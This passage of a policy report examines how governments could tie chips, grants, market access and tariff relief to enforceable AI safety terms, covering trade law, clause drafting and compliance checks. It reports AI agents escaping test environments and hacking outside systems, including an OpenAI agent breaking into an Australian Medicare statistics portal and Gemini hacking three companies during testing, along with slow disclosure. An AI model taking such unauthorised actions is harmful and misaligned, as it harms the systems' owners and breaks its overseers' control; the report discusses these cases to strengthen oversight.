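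A recipient can also accept a subsidy and then dispute its terms, as California did over other conditions on BEAD money. Advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion because they feared that the terms would override its telecoms rules. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state took the money but still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on carriers of last resort, which must serve every customer in an area. NTIA was not persuaded, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). An AI developer could similarly accept a subsidy and later dispute what its testing clause meant, so the grantor should settle the meaning before it pays.

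### Certifying countries and refusing trade with the rest

Market entry costs the grantor's treasury almost nothing, and a seller needs it for as long as it wants the customers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to use it against whole countries. A new International AI Organization would certify that a country regulates AI properly, instead of certifying individual companies or models. The proposal would work in five steps:

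1. Countries with advanced AI industries create regulators at home and work towards shared minimum standards.
2. A group of them founds the organisation, which develops the international standards with national regulators.
3. The organisation examines each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the countries that pass.
4. Participating countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
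5. In a stronger version, a country must have these bans in its own law to be certified.

The standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train and release models above a computing threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. AI companies that train on a large scale would need another, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. Before building a large model, a developer would have to describe its training plans to the regulator, and either the developer or an outside party would assess the risks. As in Belfield's agreement, the obligations fall on the state, which passes them on to companies.

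Aviation is the closest precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and can bar airlines from countries that don't. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same standards. Airlines that hope to fly to the US therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

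The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, which is that each member would prefer the others to bear the expense of punishing a country that breaks the rules. Under this step, a member would lose its own certificate if it traded with uncertified countries, so it would have to enforce the rules unless it could persuade the others to change them. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few important markets left.

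They also cite a 2022 review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims. The finding is encouraging, but governments may be more willing to accept such penalties in agreements they already intend to keep.

Border enforcement is harder for AI than for aviation. An inspector can see which airline owns a plane but can't tell from a car which AI model helped design its brakes. As more companies use AI in ordinary work, a ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains would eventually cover almost everything. Members would probably have to limit the ban to AI products and services, or rely on manufacturers' declarations. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods.

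The United States would be the most awkward case. Many leading developers are American, and federal policy since December 2025 has been to keep AI regulation "minimally burdensome". A club led by Europe could refuse to certify the United States and lose access to some of the best models, or certify it despite weak federal rules and make the certificate worth less. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme and attract others. That seems plausible only if the first members include the United States or enough of its customers to worry American developers.

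The 2023 report allows six months after a summit to agree the structure, and notes that 52 governments negotiated the founding convention of international aviation in about a month in 1944. But powerful countries mostly wanted the same things from aviation. In AI, as the report recognises, some might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. The report therefore proposes leaving most inspections to national regulators, which makes the scheme easier to join but gives the organisation less direct knowledge of what developers do.

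### Admitting one service at a time

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a coalition of democracies that would admit only AI services with proof that they meet safety standards. The coalition would take "digital border measures" against uncertified services that act autonomously for their users. Because certificates would apply to individual services, a careful developer in a poorly regulated country could still sell its product in the coalition's markets.

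The three economists prefer this lever to chip controls because they expect better algorithms to make those controls less effective. A developer will still want customers in rich countries even when it no longer needs their chips. But a coalition would find it much harder to block an open-weight model than a commercial service.

To make checks cheaper, the coalition would ask for cryptographic receipts, which are tamper-resistant records of which model version ran and what it did. The receipts would address the risk that a developer submits one version for testing and sells another. Like the attested chips that Gomes proposes, they could not show that the test was any good.

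The paper's main argument is also a reason to doubt the proposal. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI can do more and more work that people cannot afford to check, and that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both systems share blind spots. A coalition that verified every service before admitting it would need a lot of the human expertise they expect to be scarce. They do not name a certifier or specify the standard it would apply, so their proposal is much less developed than the 2023 one.

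### The EU AI Act as a working case

The European Union already makes market entry depend on safety practices. Its AI Act covers companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Within the EU this is ordinary law. For a developer in California, it works much like a condition on market access, because the developer can avoid most of it by staying out of the European market.

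The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can therefore use fines to put pressure on a developer without removing its product from the market.

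The Commission may soon use these powers. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December 2026, it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

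If those lawyers are right, the Act has a gap before a model is sold, when the model can already do damage. A condition on selling the model may not cover what happens inside the company during that time. A chip licence could, because the developer needs the hardware for training and testing.

The Commission also has to consider that blocking a model would disrupt every European business that relies on it, and that this disruption will grow as companies build more of their work around a few suppliers. A ban would still reduce the developer's revenue, so the Commission would keep its leverage but find it harder to use. Fines are more believable as a first response.

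### Tariff relief

Importing governments already cut tariffs in return for investment pledges, and could ask for AI safety practices in the same negotiations. The exporting state would usually be the party bound by the promise, and would have to pass a law or persuade its companies to comply. If the importing country's executive can set the tariff rate, it can restore the tariff quickly when the other side breaks its promise.

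However, the benefit often goes to the wrong companies. Tariffs apply to goods, so a developer that sells access to a model over the internet pays none on those sales. A cut in car tariffs might persuade a foreign government to regulate its AI companies, but those companies would gain nothing from it. Car makers would become the main lobby for compliance, though they have no control over how anyone tests a model.

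A government could instead reduce tariffs on AI hardware. Customs law can distinguish advanced chips from ordinary electronics, as the American chip tariff of January 2026 shows. An importing country could refund the duty to data-centre operators that agreed to outside testing of any large model they trained or hosted. The refund would go to companies able to meet the condition, and it would be worth most to those that buy the most chips. If an operator broke the agreement, the government could withhold the refund on its next shipment.

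A government can offer tariff relief only if it has tariffs to reduce. If its tariffs were low, it would first have to raise them, and its trading partners would reasonably regard that as a sanction. If it kept tariffs high mainly so that it could offer relief, its own buyers of chips and servers would pay higher prices.

### What trade law allows

Arms importers can demand offsets partly because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules make exceptions for military purchases. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement generally forbids its parties from seeking or imposing offsets in the non-military purchases it covers. It defines an offset as a condition that encourages local development or improves the balance of payments, such as a requirement for local content, investment or technology licensing. A government buying an AI service could probably still require the supplier to test its model.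 Requiring the supplier to hire a local laboratory for the tests would look much more like a banned offset, so officials should not include local job requirements in their safety terms.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a WTO member that lowers its tariff on a product from one member must normally do the same for all the others, without conditions. The main exceptions are free-trade agreements and preferences for developing countries. A refund that depended on what the importer did with a chip, whichever country made it, would be easier to defend than a lower rate for chips from favoured countries.

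In 2004 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld India's challenge to a European scheme that gave extra tariff cuts to 12 developing countries affected by drug production and trafficking, because the scheme had a closed list and no clear criteria for joining. The judges accepted that a donor may treat developing countries differently, but it must offer the same terms to all those with the same relevant need. A tariff preference tied to AI safety would therefore need published criteria open to every eligible country. It would also have to respond to a development, financial or trade need of the recipient, which is difficult when much of the benefit of safer AI goes to other countries.

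Market-entry conditions have a better legal basis. Trager and colleagues point out that the GATT and its counterpart for services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, if they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. WTO panels judge necessity by how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Basing the conditions on international standards also helps, because the agreement on technical barriers to trade favours such rules.

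Trager and colleagues think their import and export controls would probably pass, provided that they reduce the risks from AI. That condition is hard to meet because nobody has yet shown that certifying countries makes AI safer. An excluded country could also argue that certifying each service separately would achieve the same aim with less restriction, and cite the scheme proposed by Catalini and colleagues as evidence against Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal.

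Governments can also invoke the security exception, which covers action a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This wording gives them wide discretion, but in 2019 a WTO panel hearing Ukraine's complaint against Russia decided that it could review whether the circumstances required by the exception existed. The exception fits a chip control meant to keep weapons technology from a hostile state fairly well. It doesn't fit a requirement that friendly countries report chatbot failures, which would be legally safer under the rules on life and health.

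### Comparing the levers

The choice of lever depends partly on who is using it. The United States has strong leverage over chips, while the EU has few advanced chips to withhold but a large market. A smaller country with spare electricity could attach testing terms to data-centre leases, but it would need to offer something that rival sites did not.

Timing also matters, because market entry has the most influence once a model is ready to sell. If a chip exporter and a large importing market asked for the same tests, they could cover more of a model's life and would spare developers from meeting two sets of rules.

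| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it reaches | How fast the grantor can withdraw it | When it is spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | The United States and a few allied producers | Developers and data-centre operators that need more chips | At the next shipment | After delivery, until the buyer needs newer chips |
| Public land | The government that owns the site | Companies that build there | Slowly, by ending the lease | When the lease ends; the tenant has more to lose once it has built |
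| Grants and loans | Legislatures and funding agencies | Companies or regional governments that need the money | Immediately for unpaid tranches | At the last payment, unless the grantor can recover the money |
| Tariff relief | The importing government | Exporting states, or importers of AI hardware | Quickly, where the executive sets the rate | When the trade stops or the tariff no longer matters |
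| Market entry | Governments of large markets | Developers that sell there, wherever they are based | Usually after an investigation | When the developer no longer needs those customers |

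## Writing safety practices into enforceable terms

Whichever benefit a grantor offers, it needs terms that someone can later judge met or unmet. "Be safe" is too vague for that, and even careful legal wording can fail. In 2017 the United States lost a labour case against Guatemala, the only one to go through the full dispute procedure of an American trade agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Rights Provisions in Free Trade Agreements (FTAs)* (2023), the panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce some of its labour laws. But the United States also had to prove that the failure was "sustained or recurring" and "in a manner affecting trade", and its evidence fell short. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada therefore presumes that such a failure affects trade. A grantor would face a similar burden of proof under a safety clause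 limited to "serious" risks that "materially" affect the public.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, borrows a more promising method from aircraft certification. While a developer trains a model, the regulator lists specific requirements for its release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the regulator compares the results with the list. A grantor could draft a contract the same way. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the hard part is writing a list that is both specific and complete.

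### Four tests for a term

A safety practice makes a good term if it passes four tests:

- An outsider can observe it, so that nobody has to rely on the obligor's word.
- It is additional, meaning that the obligor would not have done it anyway.
- The obligor controls it, and does not need help or permission that others may refuse.
- It is costly to undo, so that it is likely to last when the grantor's leverage falls.

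Outsiders need to see the standard as well as the conduct. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary testing framework. The White House did not publish the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A foreign grantor that required developers to "follow the US framework" could not have checked whether they did.

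Some targets in Canada's offset policy required nothing new from contractors. The Auditor General of Canada's *Industrial and Technological Benefits* (2024) found that officials set a target of at least 15 per cent for the share of obligations met through small and medium-sized firms, when the share was already 15.1 per cent. Officials also set a target of more than five investments in training, when contractors had already made six.

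A developer's ability to keep a safety promise can depend on another government. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but reversed the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Before the reversal, a developer that had promised Britain a pre-release test would have had to break its promise or refuse the request. Arms sellers face the same difficulty, because the technology they offer as an offset may need an export licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security advises them to consult the government before offering it.

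### Six practices against the tests

Existing laws and agreements give a grantor some wording to start from:

- Securing model weights against theft is part of the EU's 2025 code of practice, which asks developers to state which kinds of attacker their security should stop.
- Customer checks show a data-centre operator who is renting its chips and for what. The January 2026 US chip rule requires some buyers to screen remote users.
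- In testing before release, specialists at a public institute look for dangerous abilities. The American framework of August 2026 covers hacking and is voluntary.
- Incident reporting means telling an authority when a model causes harm or escapes control. California's 2025 law, known as SB 53, generally allows 15 days.
- In an independent audit, outsiders check a developer's models and safety procedures. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.
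- A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it measures and limits severe risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering frameworks and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The ratings below are judgements, and they would change with the obligor and the country.

| Practice | Observable | Additional | Under the obligor's control | Costly to undo |
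| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securing model weights | Partly, with access to the site | Partly; developers already guard against rivals | Mostly, unless another company stores the weights | Yes for buildings and hardware; no for staff rules |
| Customer checks | Partly, from records | Little where export rules require them | Yes for direct customers; less for resellers' customers | No |
| Testing by a public institute | Yes | Yes where testing is voluntary | Only if the institute and the governments involved agree | No; the developer can skip the next test |
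| Incident reporting | Reports are visible; missing reports are not | Little where law requires it | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Yes, if the auditor reports to the grantor | Little for the six companies; more for others | Yes, if qualified auditors are available | No |
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Little where law requires it | Yes | Partly; the old version stays public |

None of the six practices passes every test. Most are easy to stop, so a grantor should require them repeatedly rather than reward them once.

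Publishing a safety framework is the easiest practice to observe, but the document may contain very little. Canada has required bidders for defence contracts to submit a gender and diversity plan since 2018, but the Auditor General found that officials did not score the plans. One company won a contract after stating in its plan that it did not consider gender when hiring. A grantor should therefore specify what the framework must contain, such as the test result at which the developer would delay a release.

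A reporting requirement covers only what it defines as an incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. The likely reason is that the law, as passed in 2025, counted a loss of control as an incident only if it caused death or injury. A better definition would include any case where a model accesses a system without permission, even if no one is hurt.

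The auditing agreement shows how additionality can disappear. Before December 2026, a grantor could have gained something by asking OpenAI to hire an auditor. Now it would have to ask for more, such as access to unreleased models or a copy of the auditor's findings. Laws can also remove additionality. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. A condition that duplicates a law still adds a second penalty for breaking that law, but the grantor should offer less for it than for a new commitment.

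Testing by a public institute works fairly well if the institute is independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the US Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to a White House office. A foreign developer might reasonably worry about where its test results would go.

### Paying for promises, actions or results

A grantor can release a benefit when the recipient promises to test a model, when it completes the test, or when the model achieves a particular result. Promises are the easiest to obtain, but the history of foreign aid suggests that they are worth little. From the 1980s, donors gave money to governments that promised economic reforms. Collier (2001) recounts in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality* that Kenya sold the World Bank the same agricultural reform five times in 15 years.

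Collier, who directed the Bank's research group, attributes this partly to timing. Once the money arrives, a government has little reason to keep a reform it did not want, and governments that want a reform can usually carry it out without the money. Collier also cites a study of 220 reform programmes, in which success depended on domestic politics and had no systematic relation to what donors did.

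Aid donors often paid even when recipients had not met the conditions. In *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, Svensson (2003) examined about 200 programmes and found that payments did not depend on whether the recipient reformed. In *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, Svensson (2006) blames incentives inside the agencies. Money set aside for one country usually had no other use, and managers wanted to spend their budgets. Many country departments of Sweden's aid agency paid out as much as 40 per cent of the year's money in the last two months.

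This problem may be milder for chips. While they are scarce, an exporter that refuses one buyer can sell to another, so it loses less by enforcing the terms. Svensson's remedy was to promise one sum to several countries and divide it according to performance. A chip exporter could do the same with a shared quota, although the recipients might agree not to compete.

Paying for results avoids rewarding activity that achieves nothing. In *Redesigning Conditionality*, Collier, Guillaumont and colleagues (1997) opposed putting a price on each small reform, because governments would not regard the reforms as their own and investors would not expect them to last. They wanted donors to assess a few major outcomes, such as economic growth, after the fact and adjust for influences outside the government's control.

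AI safety has no measure of results equivalent to the growth rate. Catastrophes are rare, so several years without one reveal little about how careful a developer is, and rewarding developers for reporting few incidents would encourage them to hide incidents. Results are more useful when a test can produce them on demand, for example when hired attackers try to steal a model's weights. Otherwise, a grantor should generally reward completed actions and keep the list of required actions short. Collier found that conditions were useful when governments committed to two or three vital reforms they had chosen themselves, while long lists obscured which reforms mattered.

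*Conditionality and Aid Effectiveness Re-evaluated* is more optimistic about aid. It concedes that conditions cannot make an unwilling government sustain a reform, but argues that donors can still influence policy by supporting reform. Similarly, a grantor could lend testing specialists to a country that wants to regulate AI but lacks the staff.

### Terms before and after the benefit

Requiring an action before granting the benefit removes the temptation to take the benefit and then stop. Trade agreements offer some evidence for this. *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026) reviews a 2012 study by Kim, which found that American trade partners were more likely to strengthen labour protections before an agreement took effect than afterwards. A study of EU agreements found the opposite, perhaps because the EU relied more on cooperation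 after signing and the United States more on sanctions and economic incentives.

In an analysis of 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021, binding labour terms improved rights in law but had no detectable effect in practice, and non-binding terms had no significant effect on either. A state that has agreed to AI safety practices could likewise pass a testing law and never test anything, so the grantor should ask for the first completed test as well as the law.

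Some practices, such as reporting future incidents and testing future models, can only come later. It therefore makes sense to require lasting preparations first, such as a secure site and a signed testing agreement, and to release later tranches as the obligor carries out the recurring work. The obligor also needs protection against a reversal like that of the AI Diffusion Rule. The contract could commit the grantor to issue the first licence within a fixed number of days after the preparations pass inspection.

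### How the form of an offset shaped the result

South Korea's purchase of F-16 fighters in the 1990s is among the more encouraging cases. Korean factories built most of the jets under licence, and the government also asked for the technology it needed to develop its own supersonic trainer, the T-50. The Korea Times' *Lockheed Martin's joint projects with Korea* (2011) describes extensive technology transfer under the offset, including work on the wing, flight controls and avionics. The trainer first flew in 2002, and Korean industry later built a light combat aircraft based on it, and then a more advanced fighter.

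The licensed production was a direct offset. The trainer technology is harder to classify, because it came with the F-16 sale but served a different aircraft. Its specific purpose probably mattered more to its success than whether it counted as direct. Korea knew which aircraft it wanted to build and had an air force to buy it. The government also paid 70 per cent of the development cost, so the offset was not the only reason for the success. GAO's *U.S.-Korea Fighter Coproduction Program*, a review by the US congressional watchdog, reports that the offsets' effects on technology or the economy could not be determined.

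Other Korean offsets did less well. Yang reported in *"Let's Sell First"... Overseas Defense Companies Showing Poor Offset Trade Compliance* that Airbus had agreed to buy from small Korean firms as part of a sale of tanker aircraft, but had fulfilled only 10 per cent of that obligation. Yang also reported that Lockheed Martin, which sold Korea the F-35, had refused to transfer core technology for Korea's next fighter.

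Loosely defined offsets are common. Indirect work made up 47.1 per cent of Canada's offset transactions by value from 2015 to 2019, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *The Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy* (2022), compared with the 59 per cent reported by American firms. Some indirect offsets can be specific, so these figures do not show that indirect offsets fail. But when a contract mainly sets an amount to spend, the buyer may never learn what it gained. Canada's defence industry met a target of 40 per cent revenue growth between 2014 and 2024. Inflation and wars abroad could also explain that growth, and the Auditor General found that the responsible department could not say how much of it came from the offset policy.

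A promise to spend $50 million on AI safety would resemble these spending targets, while a promise to equip a national institute and have it complete five agreed tests by a given date would be closer to the trainer project.

### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

Most testable terms rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the aim. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for careful driving. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how such proxies stop matching the aim, especially when technology changes.

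In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and the government raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link many unrestricted machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

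A party bound by such terms may also look for gaps on purpose. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth, and the Soviet Union exploited the wording with a missile that would come down before completing an orbit. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and Nvidia sold modified versions there until the United States restricted those too, a year later.

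The computing power used to train a model is the usual proxy for its danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. As algorithms improve, any fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. One of the papers they review recommends revising the threshold as often as every couple of months.

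LawAI suggests stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and making it quick to update. There is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work, and agencies often treat reviews as a formality. When access is conditional, the contract could let a named technical body lower the threshold within agreed limits, so the grantor would not need the obligor's consent each time.

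### When one deal has several aims

Safety terms also get weaker when the same deal is meant to bring in investment, revenue or political support. A minister can announce an investment and its dollar value, while the benefit of a safety test may be an accident that never happens. If the grantor judges the offer as a whole, the obligor can make up for weak safety terms by offering a larger factory. The withdrawn American chip draft of March 2026, which combined government assurances with investment in American AI, would have allowed this unless officials judged each part separately.

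Aid donors had similar trouble with political loyalty. Collier cites a finding that in the early 1990s the International Monetary Fund was more likely to approve loans to countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations. Collier cautions that there may be other explanations, but does not rule out that politics displaced the economic conditions for loans.

Extra demands can also damage the main purchase. In Canada, the economic offer typically counts for about 10 per cent of a bidder's score, but the Auditor General found three procurements in which potential bidders stayed away at least partly because of the offset requirements. The Auditor General also found that the requirements contributed to a year's delay in delivering key military equipment in another procurement.

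A grantor can protect a safety term by making it a pass-or-fail condition, so that no amount of investment can make up for a missing test. It could also require a safety official to approve the deal separately from the trade negotiators.

### Redrafting a vague clause

Suppose that a chip-exporting government proposes this term to a foreign data-centre operator:

> The operator shall ensure that advanced models trained on the licensed chips undergo adequate safety testing before deployment.

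The parties could argue about "advanced", "adequate" and "deployment" for years. The operator also cannot "ensure" anything about a customer's model unless the customer has agreed to cooperate. A testable version might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. The purpose of this clause is to find dangerous abilities before a model can cause harm. It covers any model that uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training, if any of that training takes place on the licensed chips.
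2. The operator will not start such a training run until the developer has signed these terms.
3. At least 30 working days before anyone uses the model outside a sealed test environment, the developer will give the institute named in the annex access to it, with and without its safety filters.
4. The institute will run the tests in the annex and send the results to the grantor, the operator and the developer.
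5. If the model exceeds a limit in the annex, the developer will keep it in the test environment until a new test shows that it is below the limit.
6. If the institute cannot start within ten working days, or a government forbids it to test the model, the developer will use another institute listed in the annex. The model will stay in the test environment until an institute has tested it.

The first paragraph uses the EU AI Act's threshold for its most powerful category of models. The second paragraph gives the operator a step within its own control. The third covers use by the developer's own staff, which "deployment" might not include.

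The annex would be the hardest part to write. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and note that small changes to a prompt can alter the results. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to halt development, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. The parties would have to agree on the limits before training began, when neither side knew which limits the model would exceed.

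## Checking whether the terms are met

Whether an obligor has complied with the redrafted testing clause depends on three facts: whether a training run used more than 10²⁵ operations, whether the institute got the model 30 working days before anyone used it elsewhere, and whether the model stayed in its test environment until then. At first, only the developer and the data-centre operator know these facts. The grantor can take their word or look for evidence they do not control. The table lists the main sources of evidence, from least to most independent.

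| Source of evidence | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The obligor's own report | Almost anything the obligor knows | Low for the grantor | The obligor chooses what to include, and may not have looked |
| An auditor the obligor pays | Whether internal records support the report | Fees for the obligor | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| An auditor the grantor pays | The same records, read by someone the obligor cannot dismiss | Fees for the grantor, and scarce specialists | The obligor still controls access |
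| Inspection | Conditions at a site on a given day | Trained staff, travel and the host country's consent | Inspectors miss what happens between visits |
| Technical measurement | A physical fact, such as where a chip is | High to develop, low for each check | It covers few of the facts that matter for safety |

Evidence that is more independent of the developer tends to cover less. For example, a chip's location signal is hard to dispute, but it reveals little about how a model was tested. The developer's own engineers know far more about that.

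### Reports from the obligor

American state laws on advanced AI rely heavily on what developers disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach behind California's SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. This is a sensible place to start because companies hold most of the expertise.

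Outsiders can also check whether a public promise has been kept. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The group needed no inside access to notice that a document was missing. It would have been much harder for an outsider to notice a bad result left out of a published assessment.

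When a government collects such reports for decades without matching them against other records, its totals can differ widely from other estimates, as they did for defence offsets. BIS recorded $1.41 billion of new offset agreements for 2021. Goodman's estimate for fiscal year 2021 was 18 to 25 times as high, although it covered only the Foreign Military Sales programme, in which the US government manages the sale.

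Goodman's estimate counts proposed sales, which a buyer may shrink, drop or sign years later, while BIS counts only agreements that firms have signed and reported. The fiscal year also began three months before the calendar year. Unlike Goodman's estimate, the BIS figure should include sales that companies make directly to foreign governments, which would raise it relative to Goodman's.

Both figures can be right only if firms signed just 4 to 5 per cent of the obligations that Goodman estimated. That is possible for a single year in a pandemic. Goodman's estimate for the following year fell to between $10.3 billion and $18 billion, so the method gives volatile results. Firms were also still filing in 2021, when 14 of them reported 558 transactions under older agreements, the most since 2015. But $1.41 billion is less than a third of the $4.8 billion that firms reported in an average year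 from 1993 to 2015, before adjusting for inflation. Some under-reporting seems likely, though the gap does not show how much.

The US government could largely settle the question from its own files. Companies tell the Defense and State Departments about offsets attached to a major proposed sale, and tell the Commerce Department about offset agreements once they sign them. An official with both sets of records could check what became of each proposed sale. But the records from the proposal stage have gaps. Goodman identified eight proposed sales in fiscal year 2022 for which the Defense Department probably should have told Congress about offsets and did not.

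A chip exporter should plan for this kind of matching from the start. Its licence records show how many processors an operator bought, which limits what the operator could have trained. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If an operator of that size reported no large training run all year, but its electricity bills showed the chips working constantly, the grantor would have reason to ask what they were doing. There might be an innocent explanation, since serving a popular model to customers also keeps chips busy.

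### The Medicare breach as a test of reporting duties

A developer can report only what it has noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the Australian government later released:

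| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | An internal agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later |
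| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have now heard |

OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. The company apologised for the intrusions and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), it also admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

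The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident 54 days after the breach, so the remaining 29 days were a delay in reporting. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery, like California's, would have brought the news forward by about two weeks. The 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will apply from the start of 2027 would have brought it forward by almost four weeks.

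Neither limit would have applied. Fischer and Presta find that all three states define a reportable incident in much the same narrow way, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition. In any case, a report under the Californian law would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

The EU's reporting duty is broader but unclear. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about another breakout, the hack of the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, which Pho found SB 53 had not covered. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet OpenAI may not have had to report the hack, because it caused no death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

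A contract that counts any unauthorised access as an incident would avoid these gaps, but it should also set a deadline for developers to check for incidents. If a contract with Australia had required OpenAI to review its agents' activity within 14 days of each run and send a first report within 72 hours of finding a breach, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 6 July, 66 days earlier than it did. Such a review would be expensive, and a developer would have to automate most of it, because the review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of training and evaluation runs.

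The grantor also has to be ready to receive reports. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, partly because it arrived in an inbox meant for tips from the public. The contract should name an office that receives reports at any hour and must acknowledge them, and it should require the developer to contact the victim too. It should also allow the first report to be incomplete, so that the developer has no excuse to wait until it understands everything.

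Google, like OpenAI, was slow to report an incident. Fischer and Presta recount that its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Journalists and victims will sometimes expose what a developer leaves out, but a grantor cannot rely on them to do so before it releases the next shipment of chips.

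### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can compare the developer's report with its internal records. For the testing clause, the auditor would read the logs of training runs, check when the institute received access and ask staff whether anyone used the model before then. Governments like to make the audited company pay for the audit because it costs the public nothing. The six developers that agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 will pay for their own audits.

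The arrangement has a poor record in carbon markets, where project developers choose and pay their own auditors. A carbon offset is a credit for a project that claims to prevent or remove greenhouse-gas emissions, and shares little with a defence offset except the name. *Auditors Can't Save Carbon Offsets* (Coglianese and Giles, 2025), an article in *Science*, argues that auditing will not fix the exaggerated claims in this market, because an auditor that rejects too many claims can expect to lose work to a more lenient one. The article draws on research from other industries in which auditors had the same incentive and tended to favour their clients.

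Carbon auditing is especially hard because the auditor must judge, for example, how much forest would have disappeared without the project. An auditor has less room for generous interpretation when checking whether the institute received a model on a given date. A conflict of interest matters more when the auditor must decide whether a developer's safety measures were "adequate" or its risk assessment "reasonable". A grantor that has to accept auditors paid by the company should therefore ask them factual questions.

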